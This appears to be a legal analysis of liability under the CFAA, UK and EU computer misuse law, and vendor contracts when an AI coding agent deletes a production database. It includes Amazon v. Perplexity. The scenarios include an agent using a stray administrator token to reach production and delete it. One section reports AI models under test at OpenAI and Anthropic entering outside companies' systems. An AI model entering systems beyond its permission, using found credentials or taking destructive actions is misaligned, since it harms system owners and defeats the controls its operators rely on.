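Four of the CFAA's offences could apply to deleting a database. They all involve a "protected computer", which includes almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so wiping a live database qualifies.

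| Provision | Act | Authorisation | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer | The person has none, or goes beyond what they have | Intends the access | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command | The person has none for the damage | Knows they are sending it and intends the damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer | The person has none for the access | Intends the access and is reckless about damage | Damage |
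| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer | The person has none for the access | Intends the access; the damage may be an accident | Damage and financial loss |

Being reckless means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

The last two offences apply only to people who had no permission to access the computer at all. When Congress revised these provisions in 1996, a Senate committee explained that insiders should be criminally liable only for damage they intended, while outsiders who break in should also be liable for accidental damage. Most employees whose coding agent causes accidental damage are insiders in this sense.

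With a loss as large as $600,000, a first offender faces up to ten years in prison for intentional damage and up to five for reckless damage. Accidental damage by an intruder and a basic (a)(2) offence each carry up to one year, but the maximum for the (a)(2) offence rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain.

### The civil claim

Under § 1030(g), a victim can sue whoever violated the statute. The violation must involve one of five listed kinds of harm, and for a business this nearly always means losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The victim generally has two years to sue.

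The company in the example would pass the threshold, since restoring its data cost thirty times that amount. The CFAA's definition of loss also includes revenue lost because of an interruption of service, so the company could try to claim its $200,000 in lost sales, which a contract with a tool vendor would often exclude.

The company has no violator to sue under the CFAA. Its complaint against the tool vendor would be that the product should have requested confirmation before deleting a database, and § 1030(g) expressly bars CFAA suits for negligent software design. The bar does not affect ordinary negligence or product liability claims.

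The vendor could still be liable under the CFAA if it had itself accessed the company's systems without permission. Its liability therefore depends partly on who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, was the first federal appeals court to consider this. It decided *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* on August 4, 2026. The case was about shopping, but the technology resembles that of many coding agents.

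Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.com, the process is as follows:

1. Comet requests the page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions on how to navigate the site.
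4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found the clearest description of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use Amazon's shop. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a short text that identifies a program) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. When these failed, it sued in November 2025 under § 1030(a)(2) and a similar California statute.

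#### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She considered it a close question (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026), but found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order was on hold during the appeal (Vimal, *US court overturns Amazon injunction against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

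Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2016. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. The users had agreed to this, but Facebook told Power to stop, and Power continued. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

#### Why the user "accesses" the site

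The Ninth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction without deciding whether anybody had authorisation. It found that Perplexity did not itself communicate with Amazon's servers. It also found that Perplexity did not use the Assistant as a tool to enter them, concluding that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as entering Amazon's servers.

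The Assistant also could not be the one accessing the site. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, however advanced the software. They took this definition from § 921 of the federal criminal code (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The citation is odd because § 921 defines terms for the firearms laws, but the result would be the same under the general federal definition, which covers individuals and companies but not programs.

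The judges dealt with *Power Ventures* by pointing out that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook. Most of that opinion was about authorisation, which a court considers only after finding access. The judges also compared the case with *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither company's own servers contacted the platform directly.

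The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal statute. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the defendant, even in a civil case. If Perplexity had broken the law, customers who used the Assistant might have helped it commit a crime. The judges did not think Congress had intended this when it passed a law against hacking.

The claim under California's statute failed for the same reason. The judges also thought Amazon had shown little harm. They found its argument that the Assistant might miss the best price or product comparatively weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

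#### The limits of the ruling

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled only on access under the two statutes, on the facts then before the court. They left open whether a company with greater control over its AI agent might itself be accessing a site, and whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

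The court also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. The appeal concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

#### What has happened since

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

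The dispute then returned to the district court. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon could prove that they did, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its shop the evening before. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. This is unsurprising, since the Ninth Circuit's August decision had left the terms of service as Amazon's most obvious remaining tool.

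### Criticism and a proposed alternative

Few of the lawyers who wrote about the March injunction defended it. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that the injunction made liability under a criminal statute depend on Amazon's terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, and Perplexity was not one of them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the injunction "a shockingly poor effort" and thought the appeals court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

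Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, was less satisfied. A software provider that does enough to help its users becomes the one accessing the site, but the point at which this happens is undefined. He expects that uncertainty to produce inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. He also asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them.

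A more basic objection is that the ruling makes too much depend on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' servers rather than the user's computer. Two customers could give the same instruction and get the same result, yet the provider would be accessing the site only if the agent ran on its servers.

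Wu would instead have courts ask whose task the AI agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts would presume that the provider shares the user's authorisation. The website could rebut this presumption by proving that the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for a separate project.

Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision on California's statute. Rimini downloaded support material for Oracle's customers using automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited. The court found no violation, because the customers were entitled to the material and Rimini had only collected it in a forbidden way. Wu believes the same reasoning should apply to a shopper who uses software that a site prohibits.

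The proposal is fairer than a test based on the location of a server, and it would give users some idea in advance of whether an action is legal. But it is designed for disputes in which the AI agent acts in the interest of either the user or the provider. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database helps neither, and because the tool vendor gains nothing from the deletion, Wu's exception does not apply. Wu also accepts that an AI agent's delegated rights extend only to the task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, so they do not cover deleting a production database when the task is to repair a test environment.

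### What the ruling implies for an employee

A coding agent on an employee's laptop works much like Comet. The language model usually runs on the model developer's servers, but the software that contacts the cloud host runs on the laptop. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, neither the model developer nor the tool vendor has accessed the database.

That leaves the employee as the one who might break the law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an article on the ruling, is subtitled "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." But accessing a computer is not a crime in itself. Amazon objected to the Assistant, whereas the company in the example gave the developer an account and, except in variant D, the coding agent too. If the employee is the one who accesses the database, their best defence is their own permission to access it.

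The company could also be the user, because "whoever" includes corporations. If a coding agent runs unattended every night on a service account, the company that set up the job would more naturally count as the user than the employee who last edited the job's settings. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between an employee and an employer, because Comet's users were shopping for themselves.

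Some coding agents run on the vendor's computers and connect remotely to the customer's systems. This is closer to *Power Ventures*, so the vendor could be the one accessing the database, but the customer has normally given it permission. The vendor is at risk when its agent enters the systems of another company that has not given permission.

### Off-limits areas and unauthorised damage

The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. He used a valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access.

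The Court explained that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. It described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down. Obtaining permitted information for a forbidden purpose does not count. If it did, the Court warned, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy might be committing a federal crime.

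For a coding agent, the obvious gate is the employee's role at the cloud host. If the role gives access only to the test environment, production is off limits. If it gives access to both, a rule that staff should touch production only on release days looks more like the departmental policy in Van Buren. In the Kiro incident, the Amazon engineer probably had access to production, whether or not Amazon meant to grant it.

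The Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can create a gate, or only a technical barrier can, so employers cannot be sure what effect a written ban has under the Act. "Do not open the payroll database" might count as a gate, even if the employee's login works, because it puts an area off limits. There is much less support in *Van Buren* for counting "Do not use unapproved AI tools", which restricts a method.

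An employee who is allowed to access a system can still violate the Act by intentionally damaging it without permission. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who managed IT operations at the software company ClickMotive. Angry that the company had fired a colleague, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and redirecting executives' emails, and then resigned. Repairs cost ClickMotive over $130,000.

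Prosecutors charged Thomas under (a)(5)(A). He had full access and argued that the damage was also authorised, because deleting files and changing backups were part of his job. The court found that permission to delete some files during maintenance did not include permission to sabotage the company, and that the circumstances showed he knew this.

The same reasoning applies to the first half of the invented incident. The developer had permission to delete test databases but not the production database, so the damage was unauthorised, as it was at ClickMotive. Unlike Thomas, however, the developer did not mean to harm their employer.

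### Intent

The statute used to distinguish less clearly between intending to enter a computer and intending to damage it. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had designed it to spread slowly and go unnoticed, but it copied itself faster than he expected, and many computers crashed.

Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the version of the CFAA then in force required only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

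Congress has since rewritten the provision, but Morris's rule survives in (a)(5)(C), which punishes accidental damage only when the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A developer who asks for repairs to the company's own test environment has not done anything comparable to Morris, who sent his program into computers he had no right to use.

Under (a)(5)(A), a person must intend to cause damage as well as intend to send the command that causes it. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars North America*, a civil case that a federal court in Georgia considered in 2021, the plaintiff alleged that a software update had made the entertainment systems in some cars restart repeatedly. A manufacturer means to send its updates, and a faulty one may well damage the cars. If intending to send the update were enough, every faulty update could be a federal crime.

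Likewise, a click on "approve" may show that the developer knowingly sent a command, but not that they meant to destroy the live data.

### AI models that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, the public learned that AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other companies' computer systems. OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then examined its earlier tests and found similar cases. In some tests, it had told its models that everything around them was a simulation, but because of a configuration error, this was not true. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents.

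Some people asked why the companies did not face charges, given that Morris had been convicted over an accident. Techdirt reports that commentators generally thought the CFAA probably did not apply, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, adds that the incidents caused much less damage than Morris's program. He also cites TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might have been more eager to bring charges if the models had come from a Chinese company.

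One theory for holding the companies responsible relies on recklessness. A company that knows its models may enter real systems, and runs the tests without adequate barriers, consciously takes a serious risk. Each published incident strengthens this theory by making it harder to claim that nobody knew of the risk.

A prosecution based on recklessness does not fit the statute well. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Prosecutors would have to argue that launching a model with a known tendency to break in amounts to intending the break-in. They would struggle to persuade a court, because the rule of lenity favors the defendant when a criminal statute is ambiguous.

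Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the company's models had pursued their tasks recklessly. If a model is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of the Assistant, its recklessness is not a criminal state of mind, and the finding would matter in law only as evidence of what people at Anthropic knew.

The same applies to an employee. A developer who has twice seen a coding agent pick up stray tokens and starts it again in the same folder may well be careless, but that falls short of deliberately entering a system without permission.

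### The four variants

| Variant | Permission to enter the system | Intention to cause damage | Likely result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer clicked "approve" | Yes, through the assigned role | Not after an honest mistake | No offence; (a)(5)(A) if the developer wanted to destroy the data |
| B: employer removed the approvals | Yes, and the employer chose the role | No | No offence |
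| C: coding agent used a stray token | Doubtful | No | Usually no offence; (a)(2) or (a)(5)(C) if the developer knowingly used the token |
| D: forbidden personal subscription | Yes, through the developer's own login | No | Probably no offence |

In variant A, even a request that clearly named the production database would not by itself prove intent. A developer who read the request in a hurry and mistook the production database for the test copy intended a deletion that the company had permitted. This might be gross negligence under employment law, but even gross negligence is not intent. Prosecutors would look for signs like those in *Thomas*, such as a grudge, disabled backups or an attempt to hide the deletion.

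Variant B is the easiest case under the Act. The employer had granted all the permissions, so nobody exceeded them, and the manager who chose the settings did not want to lose the database either.

In variant D, the developer broke a company rule about tools but entered systems that their own login was allowed to enter. Under *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about how to use permitted access is generally not a crime. Wu would extend this to cases where the company had tried to block the tool technically, since the developer's login remained valid. Courts have not settled that point, so a developer who disguises a forbidden tool to get past a block takes a greater risk than one who only ignores a written rule.

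Variant C is harder because a working token does not prove that its user had permission. If the developer's role did not include access to production, the database was off limits.

Even so, the offences do not fit this situation well. Section (a)(2) requires the person to have obtained information, and a deletion alone may return only a confirmation. The requirement is easier to meet if the coding agent first listed or read the contents of the database. Section (a)(5)(C) requires access without any authorisation, so a court would have to decide whether the production server was a separate computer from those the developer was allowed to use. The parties could reasonably dispute this in a cloud system, where one login may give access to hundreds of virtual servers.

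Intent is the developer's best defence. The Ninth Circuit held that the user accesses a site through an AI agent, but it did not need to decide whether a user intends every access the agent makes. Comet's users had at least asked it to go to Amazon, while the developer in variant C asked for repairs to a test environment and did not know that the token existed. Wu would look for intent in the user who assigned the task, and this task did not involve entering production.

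The position changes if the developer knowingly approved the access. Suppose the coding agent reported on screen that it had found an administrator's token and proposed to use it, and the developer agreed despite knowing that the token was off limits. The developer has then chosen to enter the production server. If that server counts as a separate computer, (a)(5)(C) could apply even though the deletion was an accident, much as the damage was in Morris's case. A developer who honestly believed that the token was for the whole team would have a much stronger defense. However, courts can treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew.

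Prosecutors also have discretion. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, they should not charge unauthorised access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised, which would protect an unwitting developer in variant C. A later administration can change this policy, but only Congress can change the offences themselves, so no executive order, including Executive Order 14409, can do so. No prosecution of an employee for accidental damage by a coding agent appears to have become public. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case.

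The risk in variant C is greatest when the stray token gives access to another company's system, because the developer's employer can forgive an intrusion into its own database but cannot authorize access to another company's system. The other company could report the intrusion or sue under § 1030(g), and if its servers were in the UK or the EU, local offences might also apply.

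## Computer misuse law in the UK and the EU

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* can apply to a developer who has never been to the country if the computer they accessed was there. Parliament passed the Act after the House of Lords cleared two men who had used an engineer's password to get into Prestel, an early online information service, and look at Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors had charged them with forgery because no law covered what they had done.

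Unlike the CFAA, the Act gives victims no right to sue. A company that loses its database can report the loss to the police, and a criminal court can order a convicted offender to pay compensation.

### Unauthorised access and unauthorised acts

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require any harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

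Section 17 of the Act defines access broadly enough that a person who alters or erases data has accessed it. British prosecutors therefore don't have to show that anyone obtained information, whereas US prosecutors do for the CFAA's basic access offence.

Section 3 of the Act, which deals with damage, applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised. They must also intend to impair a computer, a program or data, or to block access to them, or be reckless about doing so. In English law, knowingly taking a risk is reckless only if it is unreasonable to take it. Temporary harm is enough, so a developer who restores the database from a backup an hour later may still have committed the offence. The maximum sentence is ten years.

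Under the CFAA, an employee who damages data on a computer they are allowed to use can be convicted of causing that damage only if they intended it. Under the UK Act, an employee can also be convicted if they knowingly did something forbidden and recklessly risked damaging the data. But the UK Act has no equivalent of the American offence of accidental damage by an intruder.

Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Someone who should have realised that an act was unauthorised, but did not, has committed neither offence.

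### Starting a coding agent

Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats "causing an act to be done" as doing it, so a developer who starts a coding agent probably does, in law, what the agent does. Section 1 leads to the same result, because the offence involves causing a computer to perform a function.

English courts accept that a defendant may not be responsible for an act when another person made a free and informed decision to do it. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone else, because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself. The developer might similarly argue that the coding agent chose the command, but the rule requires a decision by a person, and software is not a person. No English court appears to have ruled on this argument for a coding agent.

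The developer also can't rely on the fact that the coding agent picked the target, because under both sections the person's intention need not relate to any particular computer or data. A developer who gives a coding agent a folder of stolen tokens and asks it to find a server to practise on can't escape liability by saying they did not know whose server it would be.

The developer in the example has a much better defence based on what they knew. When they typed "Repair the test environment", they believed that the company wanted the work done. An honest belief that an act is authorised is a defence to both offences, even if the belief is unreasonable, though a jury may not accept that anyone honestly held an absurd belief.

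### Who can consent, and to what

Under section 17, access is authorised if the person is entitled to control access to the data or has consent from somebody who is. For a section 3 offence, the consent must come from someone responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. In a company, this might be the head of infrastructure. A colleague who left a token in a shared folder usually cannot consent on the company's behalf.

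The leading case on employees is *Regina v Bow Street Magistrates ex parte Government of the United States* (1999), usually called *Allison*. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida could open every customer's account, but the company had authorised her to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on the details, which her accomplices used to forge cards and withdraw about $1 million from cash machines. The United States asked the UK to extradite one of the accomplices.

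The House of Lords ruled that the Act also applies to insiders, and that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The analyst's access was unauthorised even though her login worked for all the accounts. In the UK, an employer's instructions can clearly put data off limits even when the login still works. The US Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether a written rule can do so.

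Two years earlier, in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, the High Court had taken a narrower view. Two police officers had obtained details of cars from a police database for private reasons, as Van Buren later did in Georgia. The court held that people with general permission to use a computer do not commit the access offence merely because their purpose is forbidden. In *Allison* the Lords criticised this reasoning but thought the result was probably right, because the operator who ran the search for the officers had permission to run it. A developer can't use the same argument, since a coding agent, unlike the operator, has no permission of its own.

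Consent can also have unstated limits. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2007), a case note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes how David Lennon allegedly sent 500,000 emails to his former employer to overwhelm its mail server. Many appeared to come from the company's human resources manager. A youth court dismissed the charge because a mail server exists to receive email.

The High Court disagreed. It compared the company to a householder, who accepts that people will walk up the path and put letters through the door but does not agree to have the letterbox stuffed with rubbish. The judges also reasoned that, if Lennon had asked first, the company would have been happy to receive one email about his dismissal, but not half a million. Under *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon*, leaving a server open does not imply consent to everything it will accept.

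A cloud host may sensibly act on any valid token, but under *Lennon* the token would not prove that the company had consented to the deletion.

### The variants under the UK Act

In variant B, the employer had switched off the approval requests and clearly consented to the coding agent working on its systems. It is less clear whether it consented to the deletion. If the developer had asked beforehand to let the agent wipe the production database, the employer would have refused, so under the reasoning in *Lennon* the deletion may have been unauthorised. However, the employer deliberately gave up the chance to refuse when it chose those settings, which supports treating the deletion as authorised.

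The developer would not be guilty on either view, because they did not know that the coding agent would do anything the company had not allowed. The manager who chose the settings may have been reckless about the data, but they were entitled to choose those settings and so did not knowingly do anything unauthorised. A manager who had switched off the approvals against the company's security rules would have a weaker defence.

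In variant C, the access was almost certainly unauthorised. Under *Allison*, permission to access the test data does not extend to the production data, and under *Lennon*, the developer cannot rely on the fact that the token worked. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the production server was a separate computer, a point that might be difficult to prove under the CFAA. But a developer who did not know about the token did not know that the access was unauthorised, and so has committed no offence.

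This changes if the coding agent displays the token and the developer tells it to continue, knowing that the token is off limits. The developer then commits the section 1 offence even if the coding agent deletes nothing. If the developer also realises that the production data is at risk and carries on without a good reason, section 3 applies too.

In Variant D, the developer was allowed to change the data, and using a forbidden program to do so probably doesn't make the access unauthorised under section 1 of the UK Act. The developer is still at some risk under section 3, which covers any unauthorised act. A prosecutor could argue that the developer knew that running a banned tool on the company's systems was unauthorised, and was reckless about what it might do there. That argument would be weak if the developer thought the ban was about confidentiality, and more convincing if the company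 had explained that it banned the tool for deleting somebody's data.

### Reform in the UK

In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its planned laws, the government promised to update the Act through a National Security Bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the plans include new police powers, such as a "Cyber Crime Risk Order", and help for security professionals. The Act currently has no special defence for researchers who enter a system without permission in order to warn its owner about a weakness.

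The planned defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, according to people briefed on the proposals who spoke to Recorded Future News for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They would also need to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold.

To use the proposed defence, researchers would have to carry out the tests personally. Critics complained that the proposals did not deal with AI agents. Because causing an act counts as doing it, a researcher would be responsible for everything an agent did, but could not use the defence if a test by the agent did not count as personal.

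Parliament has made little progress with other proposals. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a wider defence, reports in *Latest News* (2026) that the sponsors of two proposed clauses withdrew them in February after ministers gave assurances. In July, the campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming.

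Peers have also proposed an amendment to a separate cyber security bill that would require ministers to review within a year whether section 1 needs a defence for legitimate security work. The amendment, which appears in a list published in September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), does not mention AI. The government tabled its own amendment to the bill on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

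These proposals deal with security research, police powers and incident prevention, so none of them would affect a developer whose coding agent accidentally deletes the employer's database.

### The EU directive

EU countries prosecute computer crime under their own laws, but *Directive 2013/40/EU* (2013) requires nearly all of them to punish, at a minimum, several kinds of attack on information systems, including illegal access, serious disruption of a system and the deletion of data. The conduct must be intentional and "without right", meaning that neither the owner, anyone else with rights over the system, nor national law permits it.

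Countries need not punish minor cases, and each may decide what counts as minor. The directive's preamble suggests that a case may be minor if the damage or risk is insignificant, which would not cover a $600,000 loss. The offence of illegal access also requires breaching a security measure. In variant C, lawyers could dispute whether a coding agent breaches one by presenting a genuine token it found in a file.

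According to the preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. This favours the developer in variant D. The preamble does not bind national courts in the way the articles bind governments, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

Under Article 10 of the directive, companies can also be liable for offences committed for their benefit by a senior person, or by a more junior person if a senior person's lack of supervision or control made the offence possible.

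The second rule does not apply to variant B, even though the employer removed the supervision, because it requires somebody to have committed an offence and nobody did. Nor did the company benefit from losing its own database. The rule is more likely to matter if a coding agent finds a token for a supplier's system and the developer knowingly lets it break in to finish a job on time. If managers had ignored earlier incidents of this kind, the company could be liable along with the developer.

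Germany, for example, applies these rules through section 303a of its Criminal Code, under which anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, or makes it unusable, faces up to two years in prison or a fine. Negligence is a crime in Germany only where a statute expressly makes it one, and section 303a does not. A developer who carelessly approves the deletion in variant A may therefore owe the employer months of pay without having committed a crime.

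However, German law defines intent more broadly than American law. A person acts intentionally if they consider a result possible and accept it, even if they would prefer to avoid it. If the developer in variant C sees the stray token, thinks that the production data might disappear and continues because the deadline matters more, a court could find intent. It would be negligence if the developer seriously trusted that nothing would happen. A court would have to infer the developer's state of mind from evidence such as the wording of the approval request and what the developer did next.

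German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the authorities punish companies with administrative fines. Whether the developer is prosecuted under section 303a depends largely on the employer, because prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. They can proceed without one only if they see a special public interest in prosecution.

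## What the vendors' and developers' terms of service say

A prosecution would not repay the company's losses. To make the tool vendor share the $600,000, the company has to start with the contract it accepted when it bought the coding agent, usually the vendor's standard terms. Treude found that such terms make the user responsible for the output. They differ more in how they treat the agent's actions, lost data and serious fault by the vendor.

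### Who answers for the coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025, assign responsibility most directly. They make the user responsible for all "Actions", defined as steps the software takes on the user's behalf, such as data processing and changes to other software. The user also accepts that actions may not "operate as you intended", which would cover deleting a database during a repair.

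Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no such clause. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version to June 17, 2025. That version makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for deciding when a person should review the output. The account is the customer's account with Anthropic, and the same clause also deals with compromised accounts, so the customer could argue that it covers stolen logins and not commands sent to a cloud host. Anthropic would reply that the whole session ran under the customer's account, which is probably the better reading.

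The commercial terms also define outputs as "responses", a word that fits a chatbot's replies but may not cover the commands a coding agent runs. The *Master Services Agreement* from Cognition, which sells Devin, includes actions in its definition of output.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make the customer responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do on its behalf. The customer must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. These terms override the main agreement if the two conflict. The clause does not name Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but "related agentic features" is broad enough to include it.

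Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, has a separate clause on automatic execution in its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for businesses. A customer that enables a feature that runs code without confirmation assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss. This fits variant B almost exactly. In variant A, where the developer approved the deletion, Anysphere would rely instead on a general clause that makes the customer responsible for evaluating suggestions. The automatic-execution clause is also written for features that the customer turned on and Anysphere clearly labelled. If a vendor turned such a feature on by default, the customer could argue that it had never accepted the risk.

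GitHub Copilot customers may be under different contracts. The older terms leave customers with "all responsibility" for their code, including any Copilot suggestions they use (ConductAtlas, *Customer Responsibility for All Code*). GitHub now applies those terms only to licences bought before March 5, 2026, and a notice quoted in ConductAtlas' *Document Deprecation and Transition to New Terms* moves renewals to newer terms. The main contract may be with GitHub or under a Microsoft volume licence, depending on how the customer bought the product (GitHub (2026)).

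These clauses mainly make it harder to argue that the vendor promised to prevent the deletion. None of them by itself requires the company to pay the vendor for the lost database.

### The main terms compared

OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The OpenAI column below combines the agentic clause of November 2026 with the text of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas quotes the current version's exclusion of indirect losses, which matches the May 2025 text. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, also from ConductAtlas, shows that the cap still has exceptions.

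| | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, personal | OpenAI, business | Cursor, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Customer answers for activity under its account | User answers for all actions | Customer answers for agentic features and their oversight | Customer bears the risk of automatic execution |
| Warranty of performance | None | None | Service will match its documentation | Service will substantially match its documentation |
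| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, "including" lost revenue and data | All damages, even direct ones, as far as the law allows | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses; also lost data, revenue and profits, even if direct |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | None | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, unpaid fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, customer's breach of use restrictions |
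| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses | Almost any claim connected with the user's use | Claims over its content, its applications or forbidden uses | Infringement claims over its data; claims over use that breaks the agreement |
| Backups | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | Customer must keep them |

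The vendors' indemnities would not help with a deletion because they cover only claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. They date from 2023, when customers were worried about copyright. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes Anthropic following Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering one. Even a broader indemnity of this kind would pay only for claims by outsiders, such as the hotel, not for the company's own lost sales.

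The customer's indemnities can matter more. Suppose that in variant C the stray token belonged to a supplier, the coding agent deleted the supplier's database, and the supplier sued Anysphere. Cursor's business terms forbid any use that violates another party's rights, so Anysphere could demand that the company pay for the claim, and the cap would not apply. The company would have a defence if it could show that the product's failure, not the company's use of it, had caused the violation.

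Cursor's backup clause covers only "Customer Data", which means data that the customer has sent to the service. A production database on another company's servers may never have gone to Cursor, except for any parts the coding agent read. Anysphere could still rely on its separate exclusion of lost data, which is not limited to Customer Data.

### How much of the $600,000 the company could recover

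If a company paid $2,000 a month for a tool and lost $600,000, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit its recovery to $24,000, or 4% of its loss. The company would bear the remaining $576,000 unless someone else had to pay it. The cap could be lower still for a new customer, since a company that had used the tool for three months would have paid only $6,000.

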